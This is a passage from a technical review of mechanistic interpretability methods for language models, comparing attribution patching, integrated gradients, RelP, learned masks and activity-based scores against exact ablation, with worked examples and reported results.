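Another remedy is to measure a few components exactly and use the errors to correct the other scores. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) noticed that on a single prompt, the errors of many components have the same sign. They patch a representative sample, take the median error, and add it to the scores of all the components they did not measure. They use the remaining computing time to exactly patch the components with the largest scores. On Gemma-2-9B, this lowered the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computing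 time only to patch the components with the largest scores.

Errors also recur from one prompt to the next. Learning a separate correction for each attention head from a set of calibration prompts reduced the error in the heads' average effects on factual completion by 75% to 79%, without exact measurements on the new prompts. The calibration takes so much computation that it is worthwhile only in analyses of a few thousand prompts or more.

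### Averaging gradients along a path

Integrated gradients replaces the gradient at one end of the path with an average over points along it:

score = (a − a′) × average of m′ at points between a′ and a

For min(a, 1), the gradients at 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5 are 1, 0 and 0. Their average is 1/3, so the score is 3 × 1/3 = 1. This is exactly correct only because the bend at 1 falls on the boundary between two of the three intervals. With five evenly spaced points the score is 1.2, and with ten it is 0.9. The score approaches 1 as the number of points grows.

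If a researcher can compute only one gradient, it is usually better to take it at the midpoint than at the end. *Whose Effect Is It?* reports that midpoint gradients came closer to the true effect in most of the places tested in the network. The midpoint estimate is exact whenever m is a parabola. But in the example, the midpoint is 1.5, where the gradient is still 0. A variant called expected gradients uses a random point for each prompt pair and relies on averaging over many pairs.

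The path for integrated gradients can run through the activations or through the inputs. Arora and colleagues used activations in their comparison of neurons with SAE features. They kept the original prompt and moved the component's activation from its counterfactual value to its original one in ten steps. This matches patching, but if every component moves separately, each needs its own series of runs. Zhang and Wang estimate that integrated gradients takes about 25 GPU-days per task for models with 8 billion parameters or more.

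*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) introduced a cheaper version, EAP-IG, which moves the whole input instead. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) gives the score of a component, here with the sign changed to match the formulas above, as

score = (a − a′) · (1/m) × sum of the gradients at z′ + (k/m)(z − z′), for k = 0, 1, …, m − 1

where z and z′ are the token embeddings of the original and counterfactual prompts and m is now the number of steps. Each step yields gradients for all components together, so the cost does not grow with their number. On many tasks, EAP-IG found more faithful circuits than EAP, although exact patching sometimes did better than both.

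Moving the input moves all the activations together, so the score no longer estimates the effect of patching one component alone. Suppose y = a·b and both a and b go from 0 to 1. Patching either one back to 0 lowers y from 1 to 0, so each has a true effect of 1. On the joint path, the gradient for a is the current value of b, which averages ½, so a and b each score ½. These scores add up to the total change in y, but each is half the component's true effect.

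An activation may also change at a different pace from the input. Let the input x go from 0 to 1, with a = x² and y = a². The true effect of patching a is 1, but the usual formula, which averages the gradient over even steps in x, gives 2/3. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) therefore calls this formula technically incorrect. The correct version, conductance, multiplies each gradient by the change in the activation during that step and sums the results, which gives 1 here. The two versions agreed closely in the paper's experiments on language models, so this error may matter little in practice.

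### Freezing the nonlinearities

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the output and divides it among the components of the previous layer in proportion to what each contributed, then repeats this layer by layer. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, combined this with attribution patching. They keep the activation difference but replace the gradient with a coefficient from LRP. In code, this means treating certain quantities as constants during the backward pass, while the forward pass stays as it was:

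| Operation | What the backward pass holds constant |
|---|---|
| Normalisation | The number by which the vector is divided |
| Activation function | The ratio of output to input |
| Attention | The attention weights |
| Product of two computed numbers | Half of the product, so that each factor gets half the credit |

The last rule prevents double counting. If the factors are 2 and 3, activation times gradient gives 2 × 3 = 6 for the first and 3 × 2 = 6 for the second. These scores add up to 12, but the product is 6. Halving each score brings the total to 6.

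In the saturated example, the ratio of output to input at a = 3 is 1/3. RelP holds this ratio constant and gets the correct score, (3 − 0) × 1/3 = 1, from a single backward pass. But if the counterfactual activation is 1 instead of 0, patching has no effect, since y is 1 either way, and RelP still gives (3 − 1) × 1/3 = 0.67. Holding the ratio constant replaces the curve with a straight line through zero, which works well when the counterfactual activation is close to zero but can go wrong when it is not.

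Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared RelP with attribution patching on IOI in eight models. The largest gap was for the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, where the correlation with exact patching was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. On verb agreement in a small Pythia model, RelP's circuits were about as faithful as those from integrated gradients with ten steps. Arora and colleagues found a small neuron circuit for verb agreement, and RelP was the better scoring method for finding it.

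The gains were smaller for attention outputs, likely because the backward pass holds the attention weights constant (third row of the table). In IOI, some heads influence the name movers through those weights, so they get no credit for that influence. AttnLRP, a related method, lets credit pass through the attention weights. Another, GIM, makes the softmax less saturated in the backward pass. A researcher using any of these methods has to choose rules that suit the architecture, which isn't necessary with ordinary gradients.

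These are the approximate costs for one prompt pair:

| Method | Passes through the model |
|---|---|
| Exact patching | One forward pass per component, plus the two normal runs |
| Attribution patching, EAP | Two forward, one backward |
| Second-order correction | One more backward pass for each component corrected |
| Integrated gradients over inputs, m steps | About m forward and m backward |
| Integrated gradients over activations, m steps | The same for each group of components moved together |
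| RelP | Two forward, one backward |

### Learning which components to keep

All these scores estimate the effect of changing a component, but a researcher looking for a circuit wants a set of components that work together when the others are ablated. Mask learning searches for such a set directly. Each component gets a mask value α between 0 and 1, and its activation becomes

α × (what it computes now) + (1 − α) × (its counterfactual activation)

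At α = 1 the component works normally, and at α = 0 it is fully patched. Since α can take any value in between, gradient descent can adjust all the masks at once to preserve the model's answer.

Older methods penalize the number of components kept, because training could otherwise keep all of them. The weight of this penalty needs careful tuning, and training can be unstable. Each run also gives a circuit of only one size, so comparing ten sizes requires training ten masks.

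Matryoshka Attribution drops the penalty and instead fixes how much the mask may keep, using a different amount at every training step. Each component has a score s, which starts at 0. A training step goes as follows:

1. Draw a budget k at random between 1 and n − 1, where n is the number of components, and draw a prompt pair.
2. Turn the scores into masks with α = σ(s + c), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). The constant c is the same for all components, and the algorithm chooses it so that the masks add up to k.
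3. Run the model on the original prompt with these masks.
4. Compute a loss that is low when the masked model still prefers the original answer, such as the negative of the logit difference.
5. Backpropagate the loss to the scores and update them.

For example, if three components have scores 2, 0 and −2, a budget of 1 gives a c of about −1.11 and masks of about 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04. A budget of 2 gives a c of about 1.11 and masks of about 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29. Every mask grows with the budget, but their order stays the same. After training, the researcher sorts the components from highest to lowest score, and the first k form the proposed circuit of size k, for every k. Each circuit therefore contains all the smaller ones, like a set of Russian dolls, which is where the name comes from.

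Nesting assumes that the best small circuit is part of the best larger one, which can be false. Suppose component A alone restores 3 logits, B and C restore 10 together but nothing separately, and adding just one of them to A makes no difference. The best single component is A, but the best pair is B and C, so no ordering of the components gives both. Arora and colleagues have some evidence that such cases are not the norm. They trained two older kinds of mask separately at several sizes. On average, 97% of the components in a smaller circuit were also in the larger one for the first kind, and 90% for the second.

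The method took 500 training steps, each with one backward pass, to rank attention heads and MLP blocks, and 5,000 steps to rank neurons or connections. Training older masks at a range of sizes took roughly 50 times as much compute. The method also led the MIB benchmark leaderboard at publication. However, it produces one ranking for a whole dataset, while gradient methods can also score components on a single prompt.

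The loss determines what the ranking means. Training on the logit difference also rewards removing components that lower it, such as the negative name movers, so the resulting circuit may produce a larger logit difference than the full model.

### The first training step

Despite the different approach, the first step of Matryoshka Attribution gives a form of activation times gradient. All scores are 0 at the start, so every mask has the same value, t = k/n. For each component i, let

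dᵢ = (current activation − counterfactual activation) × gradient of the logit difference

with both factors taken from the masked run. This is how fast the logit difference rises as component i's mask increases. The mask in turn responds to the score with slope t(1 − t). Raising one score also shifts the constant c, which lowers all the masks slightly to keep their sum at k. Together these give

change in sᵢ = η · t(1 − t) · (dᵢ − average of all d)

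where η is the learning rate. After one step, then, the scores rank the components by attribution patching, except that the gradient comes from a partly patched run. Subtracting the average does not affect the order.

Averaging over the random budgets gives a version of integrated gradients, because t runs from almost 0 (nearly everything patched) to almost 1 (nearly everything original). The factor t(1 − t) gives small and large budgets less weight. If the component with y = min(a, 1) is one of many, its activation in the masked run is 3t, and d is 3 until t reaches 1/3 and 0 afterwards. An even average over t gives 1, the true effect, but the weighted average is 0.78 because it counts the middle of the path more heavily.

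This derivation holds for plain gradient descent. Adam, the more common training algorithm, rescales each update. With its usual settings, the first step depends only on whether dᵢ is above or below the average, not on how far. Arora and colleagues found that losing this information made their neuron rankings worse, so they changed one of Adam's settings to avoid the loss.

Later training steps differ from integrated gradients. The slope of a mask with respect to its score is 0.25 when the mask is 0.5 but only about 0.01 when it is 0.99, so training mostly adjusts the components near the cutoff for the current budget. It evaluates them with higher-ranked components largely intact and lower-ranked ones largely patched, so a score can reflect what the other components are doing.

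### An impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that a large class of attribution methods can fail to beat random guessing at some basic questions about a model. They consider methods that assign a number to each input feature, such as a pixel or an applicant's income, relative to a baseline input. The theorem covers methods with two properties:

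- A method is *complete* if the attributions add up to the model's output on the input x minus its output on the baseline (or its average output, if there are several baselines). This is unrelated to the completeness of a circuit.
- A method is *linear* if, whenever the model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the attribution it would have if its own function were the whole model.

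Integrated gradients and SHAP, another popular method, have both properties. The theorem also assumes that the feature can vary around its current value, with at least some of the baseline outside that neighbourhood. Its other assumption is that the class of possible models is rich enough to contain any behaviour of interest near x combined with any two-piece linear function further away, which is true of neural networks of reasonable size.

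Now suppose a user wants to tell apart two possible behaviours near x, for example whether the output rises or falls as the feature increases. Bilodeau and colleagues show that for any rule based only on the attributions,

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

These are the worst-case probabilities of answering correctly when the first behaviour is the true one and when the second is. Flipping a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so the rule is not guaranteed to do better than a coin flip.

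The reason is that a complete and linear attribution depends on the output at the baseline, which can be changed without touching the model near x. Three models of one feature u show this, with the baseline at 0 and the input at 1:

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Attribution | Slope at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.25u up to 0.8, then 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1.5u up to 0.8, then 2 − u | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

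A small increase in the feature raises the first output, leaves the second unchanged and lowers the third. The attribution is 1 in every case, while the plain gradient distinguishes all three. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient always detects sensitivity to sufficiently small changes.

A worst-case theorem could be irrelevant to the networks people train, so they also tested small networks on five tabular and three image datasets. Integrated gradients and SHAP performed close to random guessing in almost all cases, at predicting whether to raise or lower a feature and at detecting whether the output was sensitive to it. Gradients and two other local methods sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method clearly beat guessing on images.

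The theorem concerns behaviour near x, so it is less of a problem for patching than it may seem. For min(a, 1) at a = 3, the gradient of 0 correctly describes the effect of a small change, and the integrated score of 1 correctly describes the effect of replacing 3 with 0. A researcher who patches in the baseline value wants the integrated score. Scores computed against one baseline can mislead when researchers use them to predict the effect of a different intervention, such as slightly adjusting the activation or replacing it with its mean.

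Bilodeau and colleagues conclude that researchers should define the task precisely and then look for "a method that directly optimizes the task". Their example is to evaluate the model many times, which works but takes a lot of compute. Under their assumptions, detecting whether a model depends on any of ten features, with over 90% sensitivity and no false alarms, takes about 20,000 evaluations.

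Arora and colleagues present Matryoshka Attribution as a method of this kind and show that the theorem does not apply to it. The method is not complete, because adding the same constant to every score leaves all the masks unchanged, which makes the sum of the scores arbitrary. It is not linear either. If there is only one component, the budget alone determines its mask and its score stays at 0, so linearity would require every component's score to be 0.

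This reply is correct, but falling outside the theorem is a weak reason to use a method. Ordinary attribution patching also falls outside it, since its scores need not add up to the total change, and it still gives a score of 0 to a component with an effect of 1. The better argument for Matryoshka Attribution is that it trains on nearly the same quantity researchers use to judge circuits. Even so, gradient descent is not guaranteed to find the best ordering, and an ordering trained with counterfactual replacements and a logit difference may not be right for another intervention or measure.

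## Do activity scores find the components that matter?

Activity scores need only recorded activations, while attribution scores and learned masks need access to a model's gradients, so activity scores would be preferable if they identified the same components. Several groups have tested this by ablating the components that activity scores rank high or low. Broadly, high activity is a fair guide to the components a model needs for almost every task, but a poor guide to those it needs specifically for one task.

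### What recorded activations leave open

Researchers usually find the SAE features behind a behaviour by checking how the features' activations vary with it across prompts. They then ablate those features, or steer with them by adding a multiple of a feature's direction to the model's activations. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) proves that activations and outputs recorded on ordinary prompts do not in general determine the effect of ablating or steering with a feature.

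The four-unit network from the first section has the same problem in two dimensions. C and C′ fire on the same inputs, so the pair (C, C′) is always either (0, 0) or (1, 1), and it contributes 0 or 2 to the output. Someone who had these records but not the network's formula could explain them with any of the following rules:

| Rule | Output at (0, 0) | Output at (1, 1) | Output at (0, 1), after zeroing C |
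|---|---|---|---|
| 2·C | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| C + C′ | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 2·C′ | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 3·C′ − C | 0 | 2 | 3 |

Every activity score, correlation or probe for C gives the same result under all four rules, because the rules give the same output on every recorded input. But zeroing C lowers the output by 2 under the first rule and raises it by 1 under the last.

Proposition 1 of Guo and colleagues is the general version. Let F be the function that turns activations into the output, x₁ one of the recorded activation vectors, and ζ a direction along which the recorded vectors never differ. Then the function

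F_ζ(x) = F(x) + ζ · (x − x₁)

matches F on every record but has a different slope along ζ. In the example, ζ is any multiple of (1, −1). Suppose that the average edit has some part along such a direction, and that F_ζ is as plausible a network as F. The average attribution score of the edit could then be any number, positive or negative.

The same problem can arise with a single unit. Unit A fires on all 100 inputs, so the records include no case where A is 0. Nearly the same is true of the massive activations in LLaMA2-7B, so nobody could have learned from the records alone that zeroing them destroys the model.

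How much the proposition matters in practice depends on how much data there is. The activations of n prompts can differ along at most n − 1 independent directions. Guo and colleagues compare prompts only within groups that share a task, an answer and a length, and their test groups contain at most 11 prompts. Their records therefore cover at most 10 directions out of thousands, and nearly all of a typical steering edit lies outside them. With enough varied prompts, the records could cover every direction, and the proposition would no longer apply. The proposition also treats F plus any linear function as a possible network, but a researcher may have reasons to exclude most of these.

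So the proposition shows that rankings by activity imply nothing about an edit without an additional assumption, not that they are usually wrong. Researchers who have the model can avoid that assumption by computing the missing slopes with one backward pass per prompt.

### Why a correlation can mispredict an edit

A correlation can mispredict an edit even with unlimited data. The simplest way to turn a correlation into a prediction is to fit a straight line to the output as a function of a feature's activation (a linear probe), then multiply its slope by the average size of the edit. Theorem 1 splits the difference between this prediction and the attribution score into three parts:

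probe's prediction − attribution score = Stein residual + omitted-variable term − edit-gradient covariance

The Stein residual compares the slope of the fitted line with the average slope of the function. If y = a³, and a is −1 on half the prompts and 1 on the rest, the fitted line has a slope of 1, while the function has a slope of 3 at both points.

The omitted-variable term appears when a feature varies with something that the edit doesn't change. Under the rule 2·C′, a probe on C finds a slope of 2, although changing C doesn't affect the output. Token positions can cause the same error. The main probe in this study reads only the last token of the prompt, while ablating a feature changes the activations at every token where the feature fires. If a feature never fires on the last token, the probe predicts that ablating it will have no effect.

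The edit-gradient covariance appears when the edit is larger on some prompts than on others, as in ablation. Suppose a unit fires with value 1 on 10% of prompts, and the output's slope with respect to it is 5 on those prompts and 0 on the rest. Zeroing the unit lowers its activation by 0.1 on average, and the average slope is 0.5, so multiplying the averages gives a predicted fall in the output of 0.05. The true average fall is 0.5, because zeroing changes the unit only on prompts where the output is sensitive to it. Steering adds the same vector on every prompt, so the covariance is zero.

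### Predicting the effects of features

Guo and colleagues compared these predictions with the results of real edits in GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, using one SAE per model. The tasks included recalling capitals, two-digit subtraction and IOI. One of their observational scores was FDFI, a measure of feature importance designed to account for correlations between features.

For example, Gemma-2-9B assigns a probability of 0.349 to "Turkish" as the continuation of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Zeroing the feature that FDFI ranks first barely changes this probability, while zeroing the feature it ranks 23rd raises it to 0.403, even though that edit is only a quarter as large. Guo and colleagues chose this example after seeing the results, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

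The systematic test covered single-feature ablations that had some effect on the answer. Gradient-based predictions got the direction of the effect right in 91–97% of cases, depending on the model, while the probe got it right in 17–35%. The probe did worse than guessing partly because the scoring counts a prediction of zero as wrong. In three of the models, the probe predicted almost no change for about a third of the features that FDFI had selected, although their attribution scores were not negligible. Almost none of these features fire on the last token. Probes that average over token positions avoid most of this problem, but they still overestimate the effects overall.

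For small steering steps, the attribution score matched the measured effect almost perfectly, as expected, since the score is the slope at the point where the step begins. The probe's slopes were typically more than 100 times too large. Guo and colleagues had picked these features for their large slopes, which tends to exaggerate the error. But for features picked by FDFI, the attribution score was still only 3–5% of the probe's slope. The attribution score was less accurate for large steps. When the step was five times a feature's maximum activation, the measured effect differed from the score by more than half for most features.

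A researcher who only wants to pick a good feature may not need an accurate prediction. In 28 comparisons among features that FDFI had already selected, the attribution score ranked the feature with the largest steering effect first 16 times. FDFI's ranking did so three times and the probe's slope once. Guo and colleagues also ablated sets of up to ten features on new prompts. For every model and task, sets chosen by attribution had larger effects than sets chosen by correlation, rank tests or probe slopes. The results for attribution and FDFI were closer. On average, attribution's sets had larger effects than FDFI's in three models and smaller effects in Gemma-2-2B.

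### Ranking the rows of a model's weights

In *Faithfulness to Refusal*, Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) tested several scores by using each to rank all 1.4 million weight-matrix rows in the attention and MLP layers of Llama-3.1-8B, then zeroing either the lowest or the highest 30%. Each row produces one output of its matrix, so zeroing the row removes that output. A good ranking should give the lowest scores to rows the model can do without.

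Mean activation is the average absolute size of a row's output. Wanda, a method for shrinking models, multiplies the size of the weights by the size of their inputs. The consensus averages a row's ranks under LRP and integrated gradients. The unedited model's perplexity is 10.6.

| Ranking | Perplexity with lowest 30% zeroed | Perplexity with highest 30% zeroed | Rank correlation between 8 and 128 texts |
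|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 762,286 | 645,432 | – |
| Wanda | 360,083 | 976,078 | 0.9998 |
| Mean activation | 139,874 | 930,749 | 0.994 |
| LRP | 830 | 8.3 million | 0.913 |
| Integrated gradients | 97.8 | 1.4 million | 0.965 |
| Consensus | 66.1 | 1.5 million | 0.945 |

The mean-activation ranking was almost the same whether Eswar and colleagues computed it from 8 texts or 128. But the two most stable rankings did far worse than the least stable one. Stability, which researchers often use as a quick check of reliability, therefore doesn't show that a score measures the right thing.

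The 30% of the model ranked lowest in the consensus was not dispensable either. Zeroing those rows cut average accuracy on eight benchmarks from 67% to 39%, while zeroing randomly chosen rows cut it to about 32%.

Mean activation did well at the top of its ranking. Zeroing the most active 5% of rows raised perplexity to about 715,000, compared with 611,000 for the top 5% by LRP and 653,000 for the top 5% by integrated gradients. A model with any of these perplexities has collapsed, so the differences between them mean little. Mean activation therefore finds rows that the model depends on heavily, but it also ranks other necessary rows near the bottom.

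Low activity was a better guide in Gemma-3-12B, but only when few enough rows were zeroed. Zeroing the least active 10% of its rows left perplexity unchanged at 19.0, while zeroing the lowest 10% by attribution raised it to between 36 and 57. At 15%, perplexity rose to 680 with mean activation and to between 60 and 71 with the attribution methods. It makes sense to trust the very bottom of an activity ranking because zeroing a row changes nothing if its output is already zero on every input, and an output close to zero usually matters little unless a later matrix amplifies it.

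Eswar and colleagues also checked whether attribution picks the right rows or only the right layers. They took as many rows from each layer as an attribution method does, but chose those rows at random. With the layer counts from integrated gradients, perplexity was 1,301, much worse than the 97.8 for the method's own rows. With the counts from LRP, it was 459, better than the 830 for LRP's own rows. Both controls are far better than choosing rows at random from the whole model, so much of attribution's advantage seems to come from the choice of layers.

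This may also explain why mean activation did so badly. The audit ranked the rows of all matrices together, but different matrices can produce outputs of very different sizes, so a ranking by raw size may take most of its top rows from a few matrices. Ranking rows within each matrix would show whether mean activation does better when it compares only rows from the same matrix.

### The distribution-shift objection

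Zeroing 30% of a model's rows puts it into states that it never encountered in training. The damage might reflect this shift more than the importance of the rows. Eswar and colleagues have four replies:

- They zero equally many rows at both ends of a ranking, so any general shock should cancel out when they subtract one perplexity from the other.
- For a random ranking this difference is close to zero or negative, so zeroing does not create a positive difference by itself.
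- Random rows from the same layers do not reproduce their results on refusal.
- In the refusal experiment, the edited models mostly stay fluent, so the effect there is not just general damage.

The subtraction is a weak defence because the collapse at the high end dominates the result. On Llama-3.1-8B, the difference is about 791,000 for mean activation and 1.54 million for the consensus, a factor of 2, even though their perplexities at the low end differ by a factor of about 2,000. The shock may also differ between the two ends, since zeroing a large output moves a network further from its normal states than zeroing a small one.

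But that should favor mean activation at the low end, where it removes the smallest outputs, and it still did badly. Distribution shift may well account for part of the damage under every ranking, but it explains less convincingly why mean activation did so much worse than attribution.

The refusal experiment comes closer to testing one behaviour. Eswar and colleagues zeroed rows that seemed to push a model towards complying with harmful requests, to see whether it would then refuse. In the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B, zeroing the rows chosen by attribution raised the refusal rate for requests about hate and crime to 82–95%. Zeroing random rows from the same layers as LRP's gave about 27%. Zeroing rows chosen by mean activation lowered refusals of hateful requests from 49% to 12%.

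The comparison is unfair to activity scores because the attribution methods compared harmful requests with similar harmless ones, while mean activation used only the size of the activations. The difference in activation between the two sets of requests would have been a better baseline. The rows found by attribution are also less specific to harmful requests than the refusal rates suggest. The edited model refused 57–88% of a set of harmless requests that look harmful, up from 30%.

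### Selectivity and coverage in image classifiers

Years earlier, researchers had tested scores that compare a unit's activity between classes of image. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, measured how selective each unit is for one class of image:

selectivity = (m₁ − m₂) / (m₁ + m₂)

Here m₁ is the unit's mean activation on the class that activates it most, and m₂ is its mean activation over all the other classes. A unit with means of 3 and 1 has a selectivity of 0.5. Selectivity poorly predicted how much ablating a unit lowered the network's overall accuracy. However, overall accuracy is not a sensitive measure of whether a unit matters for a particular class. If a unit matters for only one of ten equally common classes, removing it can lower overall accuracy by at most 10 percentage points, even if the network then gets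 every image of that class wrong.

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, raised or lowered selectivity by rewarding or penalizing it during training. In a network trained on CIFAR-10 images, they could reduce selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without lowering accuracy. Increasing selectivity made networks less accurate. Networks evidently don't need highly selective units to classify images well, but a network trained normally may still rely on the selective units it has.

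Software engineers have had a similar debate about neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose activation exceeds a cutoff on at least one test input. It is the same kind of count as the Model Utilization Index, and engineers used it to judge how thoroughly a set of inputs tests a network. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) generated test inputs that raised coverage. They found that higher coverage led to fewer detected defects, less natural inputs and more biased predictions.

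### Language neurons under ablation

LAPE, the entropy score for language-specific neurons, is a measure of selectivity too. Le and Li (2026), in *CRANE*, compared it with a method based on attribution. CRANE computes each neuron's LRP score on many texts, and picks neurons for which a few texts in the target language account for much of the variation in the score. Le and Li zeroed equally many neurons with each method in LLaMA2-7B and measured accuracy, in percent, on one multiple-choice benchmark per language:

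| Neurons zeroed | English | Chinese | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8 | 34.7 | 37.2 |
| English, by LAPE | 45.8 | 33.5 | 37.1 |
| English, by CRANE | 34.8 | 28.0 | 28.1 |
| Chinese, by LAPE | 45.9 | 34.1 | 37.8 |
| Chinese, by CRANE | 43.7 | 33.1 | 33.4 |
| Vietnamese, by LAPE | 45.5 | 33.8 | 38.3 |
| Vietnamese, by CRANE | 35.2 | 28.2 | 22.3 |

Zeroing the LAPE neurons has little effect on the scores. Zeroing random neurons does more damage, lowering the English score to 42.5% and the Chinese score to 31.7% in the controls for those languages. Zeroing CRANE's neurons has a much larger effect, but it is not very specific to the target language. Zeroing its Vietnamese neurons lowers the Vietnamese score by 15 points and the English score by 11. Zeroing its Chinese neurons hurts Chinese less than zeroing random neurons does, and it lowers the Vietnamese score the most. Le and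 Li describe the neurons as selective for a language but not exclusive to it, which fits the English and Vietnamese sets better than the Chinese one. Their study covers only one model family and three languages.

LAPE's neurons may instead matter for abilities that multiple-choice questions do not test. In *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025) zeroed LAPE neurons in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Nemo. Perplexity in the target language rose clearly, but accuracy on XNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, changed by no more than 1.5 points in Vietnamese, Hindi or Urdu.

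Mondal and colleagues conclude that setting the neurons to zero does not harm performance on tasks very much. Their results on XQuAD, where the model answers questions about a passage, do not fit this. The table gives the percentage of answers from Llama 3.1 that matched the correct one exactly:

| Language | Unchanged | LAPE neurons zeroed | Neurons from the second score zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
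| Vietnamese | 41 | 32 | 42 |
| Hindi | 38 | 23 | 38 |
| Chinese | 56 | 33 | 55 |

In Mistral Nemo, zeroing the LAPE neurons lowered the Chinese score from 47 to 14. The neurons may help a model produce text in a language more than understand it. XNLI only requires choosing between three labels, while XQuAD requires giving an answer in the right words. If the neurons do help more with producing text, LAPE finds neurons that matter, but "Chinese neurons" is too broad a name for them.

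The last column uses another activity score, which measures how often a neuron's activation exceeds a high percentile rather than zero. This score selects largely different neurons, and zeroing them barely changes the answers. So two reasonable definitions of activity can produce different sets of "language-specific" neurons for the same model, and only one of those sets has much effect on this task.

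Mondal and colleagues were mainly trying to improve performance in languages with little training data. They replaced the neurons' activations with typical values for the target language, and also fine-tuned the neurons, but neither gave consistent gains. Finding that ablation did no harm would be stronger evidence that the neurons don't matter, because a model can need a component without doing better when researchers alter it.

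### Units that respond to sentences

The best results for an activity score come from a method that neuroscientists use to find language areas in the brain. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) gave models 240 sentences and 240 strings of made-up words, each 12 words long. They counted each coordinate of the residual stream after each layer as a unit, which gave 131,072 units in a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. They used a t-test to find the units that were more active on sentences than on made-up words, and called the top 1% language units.

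Ablating these units in ten models badly damaged their performance on language benchmarks. Mistral 7B, for example, could no longer finish "The quick brown fox" and repeated the word "fool" instead. When the same number of random units were ablated, it still wrote "jumps over the lazy dog". Ablating even the top 0.125% lowered benchmark scores a lot, while ablating random units had little effect.

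This shows that the models need some of the language units, but not that they need them only for language. The units respond less to equations and computer code than to sentences, but AlKhamissi and colleagues accept that a model without them cannot do any task posed in words. People with damage to the brain's language areas can often still do arithmetic, but no such separation appeared in the models.

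Random units are also a fairly weak control, because a random sample will contain few of the coordinates that hold massive activations. If the language units include more of these coordinates, ablating them could damage the model for reasons unrelated to language. Ablating a control set with equally large activations would test this.

The same approach worked in every model for the ability that almost all tasks share, but in only a minority of models for narrower abilities. To find reasoning units, AlKhamissi and colleagues compared activations on hard and easy arithmetic, then ablated the top 1% of units and tested the models on competition mathematics. Only three of ten models showed the expected pattern, a larger drop in performance on harder questions than ablating random units caused. To find units for reasoning about other people's beliefs, they compared stories about false beliefs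 with stories about outdated photographs, and found specialised units in four of ten models. They used only one benchmark for each ability and only ten stories of each kind, so better stimuli might give better results.

### Neurons that are active on every task

Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, looked for neurons that are highly active whatever the task. They ran each model on four prompts: a general-knowledge question, a mathematics problem, a coding task and a word problem in Chinese. Within each weight matrix, they kept the rows or columns (their "neurons") with the highest mean absolute activation on all four prompts. They then zeroed a growing share of these neurons until the model's performance collapsed, and called the zeroed ones keystone neurons.

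In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, zeroing 90 neurons out of more than a million reduced accuracy on all four benchmarks to 0. Zeroing 90 random neurons changed no score by more than about 2 points, and Ji and colleagues had to zero about 144,000 random neurons to get the same effect. Large weights do not explain the result, because zeroing 90 neurons with large weights lowered the general-knowledge score only from 71% to 68%. Four different prompts of the same kinds led to nearly the same neurons.

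The keystone neurons also differ from the massive activations in LLaMA2-7B, which the model needs only as constants. Fixing the keystone neurons at their average values did as much harm as zeroing them, so the model depends on their values changing from token to token.

Ji and colleagues used ablation to decide where to cut off the list, so activity alone did not identify these neurons. Zeroing 90 neurons together also cannot show how many of them are necessary, because zeroing just a few might cause the entire collapse.

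A collapse in benchmark scores can also overstate how much a model has lost. In Qwen3-8B, zeroing 126 keystone neurons reduced all four benchmark scores to 0, but perplexity on web text rose only from 15.7 to 19.5, so the model probably kept much of what it had learned. Guessing would give about 25% on the multiple-choice benchmark, so a score of 0 suggests that the model stopped giving answers in a usable form.

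The ablation shows that without these 90 neurons, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct cannot solve mathematics problems, write code or answer general-knowledge questions. Ji and colleagues kept only neurons highly active on all four prompts, so their method discards any neuron that is highly active only on the mathematics problem.

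## Backup components and joint effects

The effects of removing components one at a time do not always add up to the effect of removing them together. In the four-unit network from the first section, for example, removing C or C′ alone has no effect, but removing both has one. For the same reason, zeroing Ji and colleagues' 90 keystone neurons one at a time would not have shown how many of them the model needs.

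### When single effects do not add up

The table shows four ways two units, x₁ and x₂, can determine an output. Both units are 1 on the input used here. A single effect is the fall in output when one unit is set to 0, and the joint effect is the fall when both are. The interaction is the joint effect minus the sum of the two single effects.

| Output | x₁ removed | x₂ removed | Both removed | Interaction |
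|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum: x₁ + x₂ | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| OR: the larger of the two | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| AND: the smaller of the two | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Difference: x₁ − x₂ | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

A ranking by single effects puts both units of the OR pair at the bottom. It counts the AND pair twice, since the two scores add up to 2 but the pair has a joint effect of only 1. The effects of the two units in the last row cancel out, so removing both changes nothing. Their individual scores are correct, but a researcher who ranks components by the size of their effects would put both near the top.

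Restoring units instead of removing them finds OR pairs and misses AND pairs, as Heimersheim and Nanda explained. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, use this to sort the connections in a circuit. They search for the circuit twice, once by noising and once by denoising. They label a connection AND if only noising finds it, OR if only denoising finds it, and ADDER (the sum in the table) if both do.

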